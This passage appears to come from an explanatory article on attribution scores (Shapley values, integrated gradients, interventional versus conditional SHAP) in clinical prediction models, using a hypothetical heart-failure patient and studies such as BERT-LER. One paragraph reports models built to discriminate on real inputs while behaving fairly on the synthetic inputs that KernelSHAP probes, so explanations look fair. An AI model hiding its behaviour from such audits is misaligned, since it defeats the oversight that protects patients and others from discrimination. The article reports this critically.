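# What attribution scores from clinical prediction models show about the model and about the patient's risk

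## Predicted risk, attribution scores and four questions about a patient

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of a health outcome from data about a patient. Researchers often publish such a model with attribution scores, which divide the model's output for one patient among the entries in that patient's record. The scores describe the model, but readers can easily mistake them for a description of the patient.

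Take a hypothetical patient, a 67-year-old woman whose doctor runs a prediction model on her health record. The output is a 12% chance that she will go into hospital with heart failure within a year. Below that figure, the software lists the entries with the largest scores:

| Entry in the record | Attribution score |
|---|---|
| Prescription for furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid | +0.62 |
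| Blood test for natriuretic peptide, a marker of strain on the heart | +0.41 |
| Type 2 diabetes with kidney complications (code E11.2) | +0.28 |
| Influenza vaccination | −0.12 |

The table does not show that furosemide is the chief danger to this woman or that diabetes accounts for 28 percentage points of her risk, though a doctor in a hurry might conclude either.

### What the model takes in and gives out

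*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction studies, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability that an event will occur later. Some models need only a few inputs. With SCORE-2, an example from *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025), a cardiologist enters a patient's age, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol readings and obtains a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Researchers publish thousands of prediction models a year, according to Collins and colleagues, and at least 731 studies of models for covid-19 appeared in the first twelve months of the pandemic.

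An electronic health record holds what staff entered during care, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and free-text notes. Much of it consists of medical codes, which are standard labels for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. Two codes can differ only in detail. In ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases, code 250.4 stands for diabetes with renal manifestations, and 250.42 stands for the same condition when the diabetes is uncontrolled and of type II or unspecified type. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) treated the two as different diagnoses when they scored their model's predictions in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*.

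Models receive these codes in different formats, which affects what an attribution score can apply to. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) includes both common formats. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, receives a count of how often each code occurs before the prediction date, so a score covers all of those occurrences together. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, receives the codes as a sequence in which each distinct code is its own token, so a score can apply to a single entry in the record.

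A health-record foundation model is a network that researchers first train on a large set of patient records, without targeting a particular outcome, and then adapt to specific predictions. One pipeline in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) converts medical codes, measurements, units and elapsed time into tokens, and sorts each numeric measurement into one of ten bands. The study evaluates its pretrained models partly on four clinical prediction tasks.

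In the data that Rajkomar and colleagues used, from two American academic medical centres, the average patient had 137,882 tokens on file at admission. A ranked list of four or even twenty entries is a very small selection from such a record.

### Absolute risk, predicted risk and how to check one against the other

Absolute risk is the proportion of patients like this one who have the outcome within a stated time. If 80 of every 1,000 women with records like hers go into hospital with heart failure within a year, her absolute risk is 8%. Predicted risk is the model's estimate of that proportion. Here the estimate is 12%, which is 1.5 times her absolute risk. Nobody can observe a proportion in a single person, so absolute risk depends on which patients count as "like this one". The proportion among all 67-year-old women will differ from the proportion among those who take furosemide.

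Two models can predict very different risks for the same patient. Rajkomar and colleagues describe a patient for whom, 24 hours after admission, their deep-learning model predicted a 19.9% risk of death in hospital and an early-warning score based on 28 factors predicted 9.3%. Across all the hospital stays in the data, 2.3% ended in death. This patient died ten days after admission. About one in eleven patients with a true risk of 9.3% die, so a single death cannot show which estimate was more accurate.

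Predicted risks can be checked against outcomes in groups of patients. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example that, among patients for whom a well-calibrated model predicted a 30% probability of an event, 30% had the event. A model can pass this check and still be wrong about individual patients. If it predicts 12% for every patient in a group, half of them could have an absolute risk of 4% and the other half 20%, and the model would still appear well calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a stricter standard, under which predictions match observed rates for every combination of inputs, but consider it unachievable in practice.

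Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 0.5 for a model that cannot separate the two groups and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its ROC-AUC was 0.91. This means that if we randomly pick one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, there is a 91% chance that the model gave the woman with the malignant tumour the higher risk.

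A model can rank patients well and still estimate their risks poorly. In the same 894 women, surgeons found 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of ADNEX's predictions implied. Van Calster and colleagues also consider what would happen if every ADNEX prediction were divided by 100. A 90% risk of cancer would be reported as 0.9%, and a surgeon who relied on that figure would advise against the more extensive operation. The ROC-AUC would still be 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change.

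The last basic quantity is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is a probability. Many models add up evidence on this scale and then convert the total to a probability. A predicted risk of 12% corresponds to odds of 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136, and to log-odds of −1.99. The scores in the hypothetical patient's table are on this scale, so the +0.28 beside diabetes does not mean 28 percentage points.

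### Four questions

The doctor with the list in front of her may have any of four questions in mind.

She may want to know which inputs moved the model's output, for example whether the figure would have been lower than 12% without the furosemide entry. This question is about the software, and an analyst can answer it with experiments on the model, changing or removing entries and recording what happens to the output. Attribution methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients are attempts to answer it. Shapley values average an entry's effect over all the orders in which entries could be added, while integrated gradients sum the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the record.

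The answer depends on the model as well as on the patient. For the patient whom Rajkomar and colleagues describe, the highlighted entries included notes of fluid around the lungs caused by cancer, antibiotics, and a nursing assessment of the risk of pressure ulcers. These highlights came from networks that the researchers had trained separately on different types of data for the demonstration. For the same patient on the same day, the top predictors in the early-warning score were albumin, blood urea nitrogen, pulse and white blood cell count.

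Or the doctor may want to know how likely the outcome is for this patient. For that she needs the predicted risk rather than the scores. Support for this prediction comes from following patients in a setting like hers and comparing the model's predicted risks with what happened to them.

Third, she may be asking about treatment, such as what would happen if her patient stopped furosemide or if the patient's diabetes were better controlled. Randomised trials give the strongest evidence on the effect of changing a factor. Where a trial is impossible or unethical, researchers can use non-randomised studies with causal inference methods. Carriero and colleagues follow the statistician Galit Shmueli in dividing statistical work into description, prediction and explanation, and they reserve the word "explanation" for causal questions of this kind. They class the output of what the field calls explainable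 AI as description.

Finally, she may be asking which facts in the record should change the patient's care. A fact can matter a great deal to care without influencing the prediction. For example, an allergy to a drug she is about to prescribe should change the prescription, even though it may have a score of zero in a heart-failure model. The relevant evidence is a comparison of what happens to patients when clinicians act on a fact and when they do not, weighing the benefits and harms of each.

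That weighing is not part of the prediction model. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues discuss a commonly recommended threshold of 10%, above which a surgeon would choose the more extensive operation. A surgeon who uses this threshold accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40% as reasonable. A woman with a predicted risk of 12% would therefore have the extensive operation under a 10% threshold and the conservative one under a 40% threshold, even though her record, predicted risk and attribution scores would be the same.

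### How often attribution scores accompany clinical models

Attribution is now close to routine in some fields. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes in intensive-care patients with sepsis. Of these studies, 64 included some form of explanation, most often SHAP, the common name for attribution by Shapley values. Only 38 reported calibration, and three included any prospective evaluation. Readers of this literature are therefore more likely to learn which inputs a model relied on than whether its risk estimates were right. Most of the explanations ranked predictors across groups of patients, and few studies connected the explanations to a risk threshold or a treatment decision.

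The habit is not universal. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found an explicit explanation method in only 16 of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found one in 61 of 121 studies. Most of those 61 ranked inputs by importance for the model as a whole, and nine used SHAP.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, give an example of what a clinician may see. They studied 829 patients with a liver abscess caused by the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, of whom 21.95% had a recurrence. Their XGBoost model takes nine inputs, including age, diabetes and the level of procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection. For individual patients they print waterfall plots, in which coloured bars lead step by step from a starting value to the model's final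 output. The plot for a patient without recurrence ends at −4.71, and the one for a patient with recurrence ends at 0.809. The first number is negative, so it cannot be a probability. If both are log-odds, they correspond to predicted risks of about 0.9% and 69%, although 0.809 looks like a probability of 81%.

The same paper's abstract describes the web calculator as helping clinicians to identify high-risk patients and "implement personalized interventions", but its methods section describes it as a research prototype that nobody has tested prospectively. In the discussion, the authors add that the SHAP results reflect statistical associations and not definitive causal relationships. Such caveats are now common. For example, *Association of the systemic immune-inflammation index with consciousness disturbance* states in the caption of its single-patient plots that SHAP does not establish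 causality, biological mechanism or clinical validity.

Methodological guidance also includes this warning, although not always consistently. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) recommends SHAP as one tool for interpreting a finished model and cautions that its output is not evidence of causal effects. It also proposes that a model should fail review when its explanations rest mainly on predictors without a plausible causal mechanism. The hypothetical patient's model might well fail on that criterion. Doctors tend to order a natriuretic peptide test when they already suspect heart failure, so the order may predict admission very well even though it does not cause heart failure.

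## How attribution scores are computed, and whether they describe the model or the data

The +0.41 beside the natriuretic peptide test in the hypothetical patient's table would come from running the model many times on altered versions of her record. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) describes Shapley values and integrated gradients as two central methods for doing this. Both compare the patient's record with a reference input, such as an empty record or an average patient, and divide the difference between the model's outputs for the two among the entries in the record.

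### Shapley values

The Shapley value began in game theory as a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. In attribution, the inputs take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the earnings. For a record with d inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those inputs are present. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The score is therefore the average change in output from adding i, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

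Consider a model that reads two medical codes, A and B. Its output is 0.05 for a record with neither code, 0.10 with A alone, 0.15 with B alone and 0.40 with both. For a patient with both codes there are two possible orders:

| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
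| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The two scores add up to 0.35, which is the distance from the reference output of 0.05 to the patient's output of 0.40.

Neither score measures how much the output would change if the code were deleted. If an analyst deletes A from this patient's record, the output falls from 0.40 to 0.15, a drop of 0.25. The score is only 0.15 because it averages that drop with the 0.05 that A adds on its own. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about using scores to guide action: the effect of changing one input is only one of the many differences in the average. A doctor who wants to know whether the 12% would have been lower without the furosemide entry needs the model's output with that entry deleted.

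The method averages over orders because Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four conditions, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out. The scores must add up to the total change. Two inputs with identical effects must get the same score, and an input that never changes v must get zero. If v is the sum of two functions, each input's score must be the sum of its scores for those functions.

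The proof splits v into pieces, as the two codes illustrate. A alone adds 0.05, B alone adds 0.10, and a further 0.20 is added only when both are present. The first piece is credited to A and the second to B. A and B are interchangeable in the third piece, so under the equal-treatment condition each gets 0.10 of it. A's score is therefore 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and B's is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

The even split is a convention, and nothing in the model shows that half of the joint effect came from A. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and each average zero. All the inputs get the same score, whatever their values. If two inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5.

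They also describe a model with a single input x, which averages zero across the population, and the output 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 gets an attribution score of +2, but the output is already at its maximum of 2, so any change in x would lower it. That person might wrongly take the positive score to mean that a higher x would raise the output further.

Redundant inputs cause another problem. Suppose that either of two codes is enough to raise a model's output from 0.05 to 0.25. For a patient with both, each code gets a score of 0.10, yet deleting either one would leave the output at 0.25. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions, an input irrelevant to a prediction can get a higher score than a relevant one, and a relevant input can get exactly zero. The proofs do not show how often this happens in clinical models, but they do show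 that even exact Shapley values are not guaranteed to rank inputs by relevance.

Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because a record with d inputs has 2^d sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs, which gives more than a million sets. The hospital records that Rajkomar and colleagues used were, on average, thousands of times longer. Software therefore uses faster methods. One samples a limited number of orders. Another, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted regression to the outputs for a sample of sets. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values exactly in a reasonable time.

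### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed collecting gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the record x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the patient's record. The integral is the average gradient with respect to input i along this path, and the factor in front is the change in input i from the reference to the patient's record.

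The two-code example also works here if the model accepts values between 0 and 1. The formula 0.05 + 0.05a + 0.10b + 0.20ab reproduces all four outputs when a and b stand for the presence of A and B. The gradient for a is 0.05 + 0.20b, which rises from 0.05 to 0.25 along the straight line and averages 0.15. The gradient for b rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and averages 0.20, so both scores are the same as before.

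Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same prediction. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) use the example of a function that cubes the sum of two inputs, with values 5 and 1 and a reference value of zero for each. Integrated gradients divide the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. The scores differ because Shapley values switch each input on in a single jump and average over the possible orders, whereas integrated gradients move all the inputs together. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that if each input is switched on in many small steps, and the results are averaged over all orders of those steps, the Shapley result approaches integrated gradients as the steps shrink.

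A medical code cannot be 40% present in a transformer's input, so an analyst who uses integrated gradients on such a model works with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents its tokens. The calculation has four steps:

1. The software looks up the embedding of each code in the record. Real embeddings are much longer, but suppose that one code has the embedding (0.8, −0.5).
2. The analyst chooses a reference embedding. For text models, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest a vector of zeros.
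3. The software moves the embeddings of all the tokens together from the reference to their actual values in small steps. It computes the gradients at each step and averages them. Suppose that the averages for this code are 0.3 and 0.2.
4. For each dimension, the software multiplies the average gradient by the distance travelled, and then adds the results. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.10, so the code's score is 0.14.

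The method's reliance on points along the line is a weakness. An embedding halfway between zero and the embedding for diabetes generally does not represent any code and did not appear in the model's training data. Murphy and Shrestha tested the effect of such points with a simple function of two inputs that had a bump in one place. They moved the bump in a circle around the origin and recorded the scores for one fixed point. The scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line between the reference input and the fixed point, even though the bump always stayed far from the fixed point. A code's score can likewise depend on how the model responds to inputs that resemble no patient.

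Integrated gradients also require a model with gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi note that this excludes collections of decision trees, so an analyst can use the method on a transformer but not on an XGBoost model.

### Dividing a difference from a reference

Both methods have a property called completeness or additivity, which also appears in the literature as efficiency or local accuracy. The scores add up to the difference between the patient's output and the reference output:

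f(x) − f(x′) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Lundberg and Lee (2017) write the same relation as a starting value plus the scores in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. For Shapley values, the relation holds because the changes from adding features in any single order add up to the full difference between the starting value and the model's output, so their averages over orders do too. For integrated gradients, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives it from the fundamental theorem of line integrals, by which the small changes along a path add up to the total change between its ends. The last step for a token model is a sum over dimensions because the scores would no longer add up if the software took the largest dimension or the average instead.

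Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the whole difference, but not that they divide it sensibly, so it is not evidence that the scores are accurate. In the example with two codes, scores of 0.35 and 0 would also add up to 0.35, and so would the 0.05 and 0.30 that come from always adding A first.

Every score also depends on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey use a model that outputs 1 when two inputs are both 1, and 0 when either is 0. For a patient with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5 if both are 0 in the reference input. If only the second is 0 in the reference input, the scores are 0 and 1. The model and the patient are the same in both calculations, but the patient is compared with a different person. Common reference inputs are a vector of zeros, the population mean and a sample of patients from the training data. The choice affects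 the clinical interpretation of a score as well as its size.

When the reference is a whole population, the starting value is the average output. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no realistic case with that output. For example, if a model gives half of its patients 0.05 and the other half 0.25, the average is 0.15, and a patient's scores account for the difference between their output and one that no patient has.

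### Two ways to treat a missing input

The Shapley formula uses v(S), the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present, but most models cannot run on an incomplete record. If the inputs are medical codes, an analyst can treat the codes outside S as absent from the patient's record. Age and blood pressure have no such empty value, and even with codes, many analysts prefer to compare the patient with a population. In both cases, the analyst has to decide how to fill in the missing inputs.

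The interventional version fills them in with values from the population, regardless of the inputs that are present. If X stands for a randomly chosen patient and x for the patient at hand, then

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

where E is the average, x_S are this patient's values for the inputs in S, and X_rest are the random patient's values for the others. The conditional version, which some papers call observational, uses only patients who match this one on the inputs in S:

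v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The conditional version estimates the missing inputs from the known ones. If the only known input is a prescription for insulin, it uses the rate of diabetes among people who take insulin, while the interventional version uses the rate in the whole population.

A small case shows the consequence. Suppose that a model's output is 0.05 + 0.20 × A, so that B has no effect on it. Half of patients have A, and B appears in a record exactly when A does. For a patient with both codes, the two versions assign these outputs:

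| Codes known | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B only | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The versions differ only in the third row. The interventional version keeps A at its population rate of one half even when B is known, so the average output stays at 0.15. The conditional version uses the fact that everyone with B also has A, so the output is 0.25.

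In the interventional version, code A adds 0.10 whether it comes first or second, and code B adds nothing, so their scores are 0.10 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever code comes first adds 0.10 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.05. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.10, the difference between the average output and this patient's output. The conditional version gives B half of the total, even though the model never uses it, because B is informative about the patient.

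### The case against the conditional version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the right one. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the values entered into the software. A and B may always occur together in patients, but an analyst can still enter B without A, and the output depends only on what the analyst enters. In this narrow sense the entries cause the output, regardless of what causes what in the patient. Janzing and colleagues want a score to measure the effect of setting an entry to a value. Setting one entry doesn't change the others, so values for the missing entries should be drawn from the population without inferring them from the entry that was set. Their first example resembles the case of A and B, but the two inputs are always identical and the model's output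 equals the first. When both inputs are 1, the conditional version gives the second input a score of one quarter, even though the model doesn't use it.

They also ran experiments on linear models, including one on 10,299 recordings of movement from smartphones. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of the 561 measurements at random and fitted a model that predicted one from the other three. They took the correct score to be an input's coefficient times its distance from the mean, and concluded that the interventional version was the better choice. Their definition of the correct score largely determined this conclusion, because for a linear model that product is exactly the interventional Shapley value, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The experiments are more useful for measuring how far conditional scores can differ from what the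 coefficients imply.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in medical data. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 patients with diabetes to predict how the disease would progress over a year. Of the ten available inputs, the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Someone checking the model for fairness could wrongly conclude from these scores that it relied on a patient's sex.

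Conditional scores can have the wrong sign. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the output is 100x + y, and a third of the population has both x and y, a third has only x, and a third has only y. Having y always raises the output by 1. Yet for a person with both, the score for y is −7.9, and for a person with only x, the score for the absence of y is +16.1. This happens because everyone without y has x, so learning that a person lacks y makes a high output more likely.

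It can also be hard to find enough matching patients. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every one of a patient's input values is unique in the data, all the inputs get equal scores, even if the model depends on only one of them, because any single value identifies the patient. Analysts can avoid this by smoothing the data or assuming a statistical distribution, but each choice gives different scores. Long health records are likely to make the problem worse, since few patients share more than a handful of codes.

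Kumar and colleagues add that conditional scores depend on how many overlapping inputs an analyst counts. Suppose the four figures from the first example, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, are the average outputs for all patients, for those with A, for those with B and for those with both. A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.20. Now add a third code, C, which appears in a record exactly when B does. The scores become 0.183 for A and 0.083 each for B and C. C adds no information, yet A's score has risen, and B and C together score 0.167, which is less than A's score and less than B's original score. Medical records contain many near-duplicates, such as a diagnosis and a drug that doctors prescribe only for it. One proposed remedy uses knowledge of cause and effect to restrict the orders in which inputs can be added.

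### Records that could not exist

The interventional version avoids these problems by breaking the links between inputs, but this can create unrealistic records. When the software fills in missing codes from other patients, it can put a pregnancy code into the record of an 80-year-old man. The training data contained no such record, so the data did not constrain the model's output for it, but the average still includes that output.

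The case of A and B shows how large the effect can be. A second model could give every real patient the same output as the first, 0.25 with both codes and 0.05 with neither. Its output for A without B is also 0.25, but for B without A it is 0.65. No test on real records could distinguish the two models, because no patient has B without A. For a patient with both codes, however, the second model's interventional value for "B only" is the average of 0.25 and 0.65, which is 0.45. Its interventional scores are therefore −0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, compared with 0.10 and 0 for the first model. The conditional scores are 0.05 for each code in both models, because the conditional version never uses the output for B without A.

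A doctor who saw a negative score for A would be misled about how the model treats real records. The interventional scores can be defended because the second model does depend on B in a way that the first does not, but that dependence never affects a patient.

Kumar and colleagues give a general example of a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. Filling in the third from the population almost always breaks that rule. They also describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on a protected characteristic for realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. As a result, the explanations made the models look fair.

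Kumar and colleagues therefore call the choice between the versions a "catch-22". The conditional version requires analysts to model how all the inputs are related, and the interventional version relies on the model's behaviour where it has no data. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful when used for the right question. They describe the interventional version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data", and support this with one application of each.

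In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on a lending company's records to predict which applicants would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by each type of score, then set up to ten of them to the population mean, starting with the highest. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They explain that this was almost inevitable with a linear model, because the interventional score measures how far the output moves when an input returns to its mean. The result still matters to an applicant who wants to know what the lender's model responds to, since changing an input the model does not use will not change the decision.

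The second application used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional scores did, because conditional scores also give credit to correlated genes that the lasso dropped.

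Part of that advantage came from the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, interventional scores also recovered more of the true genes. This approach took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities behind the conditional scores took six hours. The drug response was also simulated, with no unrecorded factor that influenced both the genes and the outcome. Such factors may be missing from a real health record, so the experiment does not show that conditional scores find the causes of a disease.

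Their third dataset, a national health survey of 25,535 Americans, is closer to clinical prediction. Chen and colleagues used it to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional score for body mass index was zero. The conditional score was not, because body mass index correlates with the inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores to detect bias. If developers remove ethnicity from a model and the conditional scores for ethnicity remain large, other inputs may be standing in for it. They acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can detect the same thing.

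This reply resolves part of the dispute. The doctor who asks what moved the 12% is asking about the model, and a conditional score could direct her to an entry that had no effect on the output. A researcher who wants to know which codes carry information about heart failure has a reason to use the conditional version, since an interventional score of zero may only mean that the model relied on a near-duplicate. The reply does less to answer the objection about impossible records, which still applies when the question is about the model. Chen and colleagues accept that independent inputs are the best case, because the two versions then agree, but diagnoses, drugs and tests in a health record are seldom independent.

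Clinical researchers use SHAP to learn about data. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) studied falls and related injuries in 245,614 Scottish patients. It used SHAP scores from a complex model to decide which of 58 predictors to keep in a simpler statistical model. Cutting the list to 36 lowered the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by when they have the event, by only 0.001. This result supports dropping the other 22 predictors from the simpler model, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated to falls, because the remaining predictors may carry the same information.

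### What SHAP software computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but these are hard to compute. Their KernelSHAP method therefore assumes that the inputs are independent and fills in missing ones with values from the population, which produces interventional scores. Janzing and colleagues consider this mismatch fortunate and warn against "improving" the software by making it conditional.

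For decision trees, including XGBoost models, the result depends on the settings. TreeSHAP's interventional option needs a background dataset of patients from which to fill in missing inputs. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) states that the software uses this option by default whenever the user supplies such a dataset. SHAP's current documentation names the default "auto". The documentation for a community version of SHAP lists the interventional option as the default, or "tree_path_dependent" if the user supplies no data. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent option by default.

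The path-dependent option follows the patient's record down each tree. Where a tree splits on a missing input, the software takes both branches and weights them by the number of training patients who went each way. Kumar and colleagues class this as conditional, but they note that it cannot give credit to an input the model does not use, because the trees hold no information about such inputs. In the earlier case, if a tree splits only on A, the path-dependent scores are 0.10 for A and 0 for B, the same as the interventional scores. The two options can give different scores when a model uses several correlated inputs. An analyst who wants fully conditional scores needs other software, such as the R package that Janzing and colleagues used for comparison.

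A study that reports only "SHAP values for an XGBoost model" could therefore have used either calculation. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so readers can learn the assumptions behind published scores. For a tree model, the most useful details are the option the analyst chose and the patients in the background dataset, because a different set of patients changes the reference output and so changes every score.

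## What a high score on a medical code means

A large positive score for a diagnosis code means that the code raised the model's output compared with the reference input. It does not necessarily mean that patients with the code have a worse outlook. The score also depends on how the researchers defined the outcome and why someone entered the code.

*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) presents BERT-LER, a model that is a good illustration of the difference between what a score shows about the model and what it shows about the patient's risk. The paper describes the study protocol in enough detail for a reader to compare the top-ranked codes with the rules for choosing patients and defining outcomes.

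### How BERT-LER reads and scores a record

Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the drug company Sanofi, used de-identified records from about 75 million patients. Roughly half the patients were available for pretraining, in which the software hides 15% of the tokens in a record and the model learns to fill them in. The researchers then adapted the model to three asthma prediction tasks using patients from the other half, and to 14 other tasks using EHRShot, a public benchmark of 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients.

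The model reads up to 512 tokens from at most five years of a patient's history. Its vocabulary of about 153,500 tokens covers diagnoses, drugs, procedures, vaccines, laboratory tests and demographic categories. Each laboratory result has a token for the test and a separate label for the value, from 1 for the lowest tenth of results to 10 for the highest.

Because the value has its own label, Du and colleagues could remove the values and still leave a record of which tests each patient had. They also trained a model on diagnoses and demographic data alone. The ROC-AUCs were:

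| Prediction | Full model | Test values removed | Diagnoses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia on a blood test | 0.910 | 0.787 | 0.688 |
| Low blood sodium | 0.867 | 0.698 | 0.63 |
| Low platelet count | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.708 |
| Loss of asthma control | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.622 |
| Asthma exacerbation | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.665 |

The researchers used integrated gradients to explain the predictions, partly because the amount of computation does not grow with the length of the record. The reference input for most codes is a vector of zeros. For laboratory values it is the middle of the percentile range, and for a demographic token such as "female" it is the average embedding of all tokens in that category.

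For anaemia, high red blood cell results pushed the output towards a normal test, and codes for functional gut disorders pushed it towards an abnormal one. For loss of asthma control, the top-ranked codes included every grade of asthma, several versions of the inhaled drug albuterol, combination inhalers, the tablet montelukast, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and obesity. Du and colleagues find that most of these agree with clinical expectations and with the rankings from two other models. That makes the list plausible, but several of the high scores have explanations largely unrelated to the patient's lungs.

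### A mild diagnosis compared with an empty entry

The code for mild intermittent asthma ranks near the top for loss of control, along with the codes for mild, moderate and severe persistent asthma. Du and colleagues suggest that any level of persistent or symptomatic asthma is a sign of poorly controlled disease. The choice of reference is a simpler explanation. The score for mild intermittent asthma measures how the output changes when that code replaces a vector of zeros, so it does not compare mild intermittent asthma with a more severe grade.

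Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the log-odds for mild intermittent asthma and 0.9 for severe persistent asthma. The mild code scores +0.3 against an empty entry and −0.6 against the severe code. If half the patients have each code, the average contribution is 0.6, so the mild code scores −0.3 against the average patient. A doctor who wants to compare her patient with other people with asthma needs one of the negative scores, but a ranking that uses an empty entry as the reference gives her the positive one.

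An empty entry is a strange point of comparison for asthma codes in this study, because the protocol required every patient to have an asthma diagnosis. Du and colleagues recognised the same problem with demographic tokens. Every record has an age and a sex, so they judged that a vector of zeros was not neutral and would inflate the scores.

Observed outcomes would show whether patients with the mild intermittent code have a worse outlook than average. In the test set, 1,636 of 4,108 patients (40%) lost control of their asthma. If only 30% of patients with the code did, their outlook would be better than average despite the code's positive score. Du and colleagues report attribution scores for individual codes but not the outcome rates for patients with those codes.

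Such rates would also need careful reading, because the protocol removed patients who died or started a biologic drug for severe asthma during the follow-up year. That group probably included some of the worst outcomes, so the remaining patients with a severe code may look healthier than patients with that code generally are. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions can bias the study towards milder disease.

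### Outcomes defined by the same codes

"Loss of control" sounds like something a patient would feel, but here it is a set of rules applied to the record. A patient counted as symptomatic in the follow-up year if any of the following happened:

- the doctor moved the patient up to a stronger level of treatment;
- the patient received six or more prescriptions for a short-acting reliever inhaler;
- the doctor recorded breathlessness, wheezing, chest pain or a cough at an outpatient visit for asthma;
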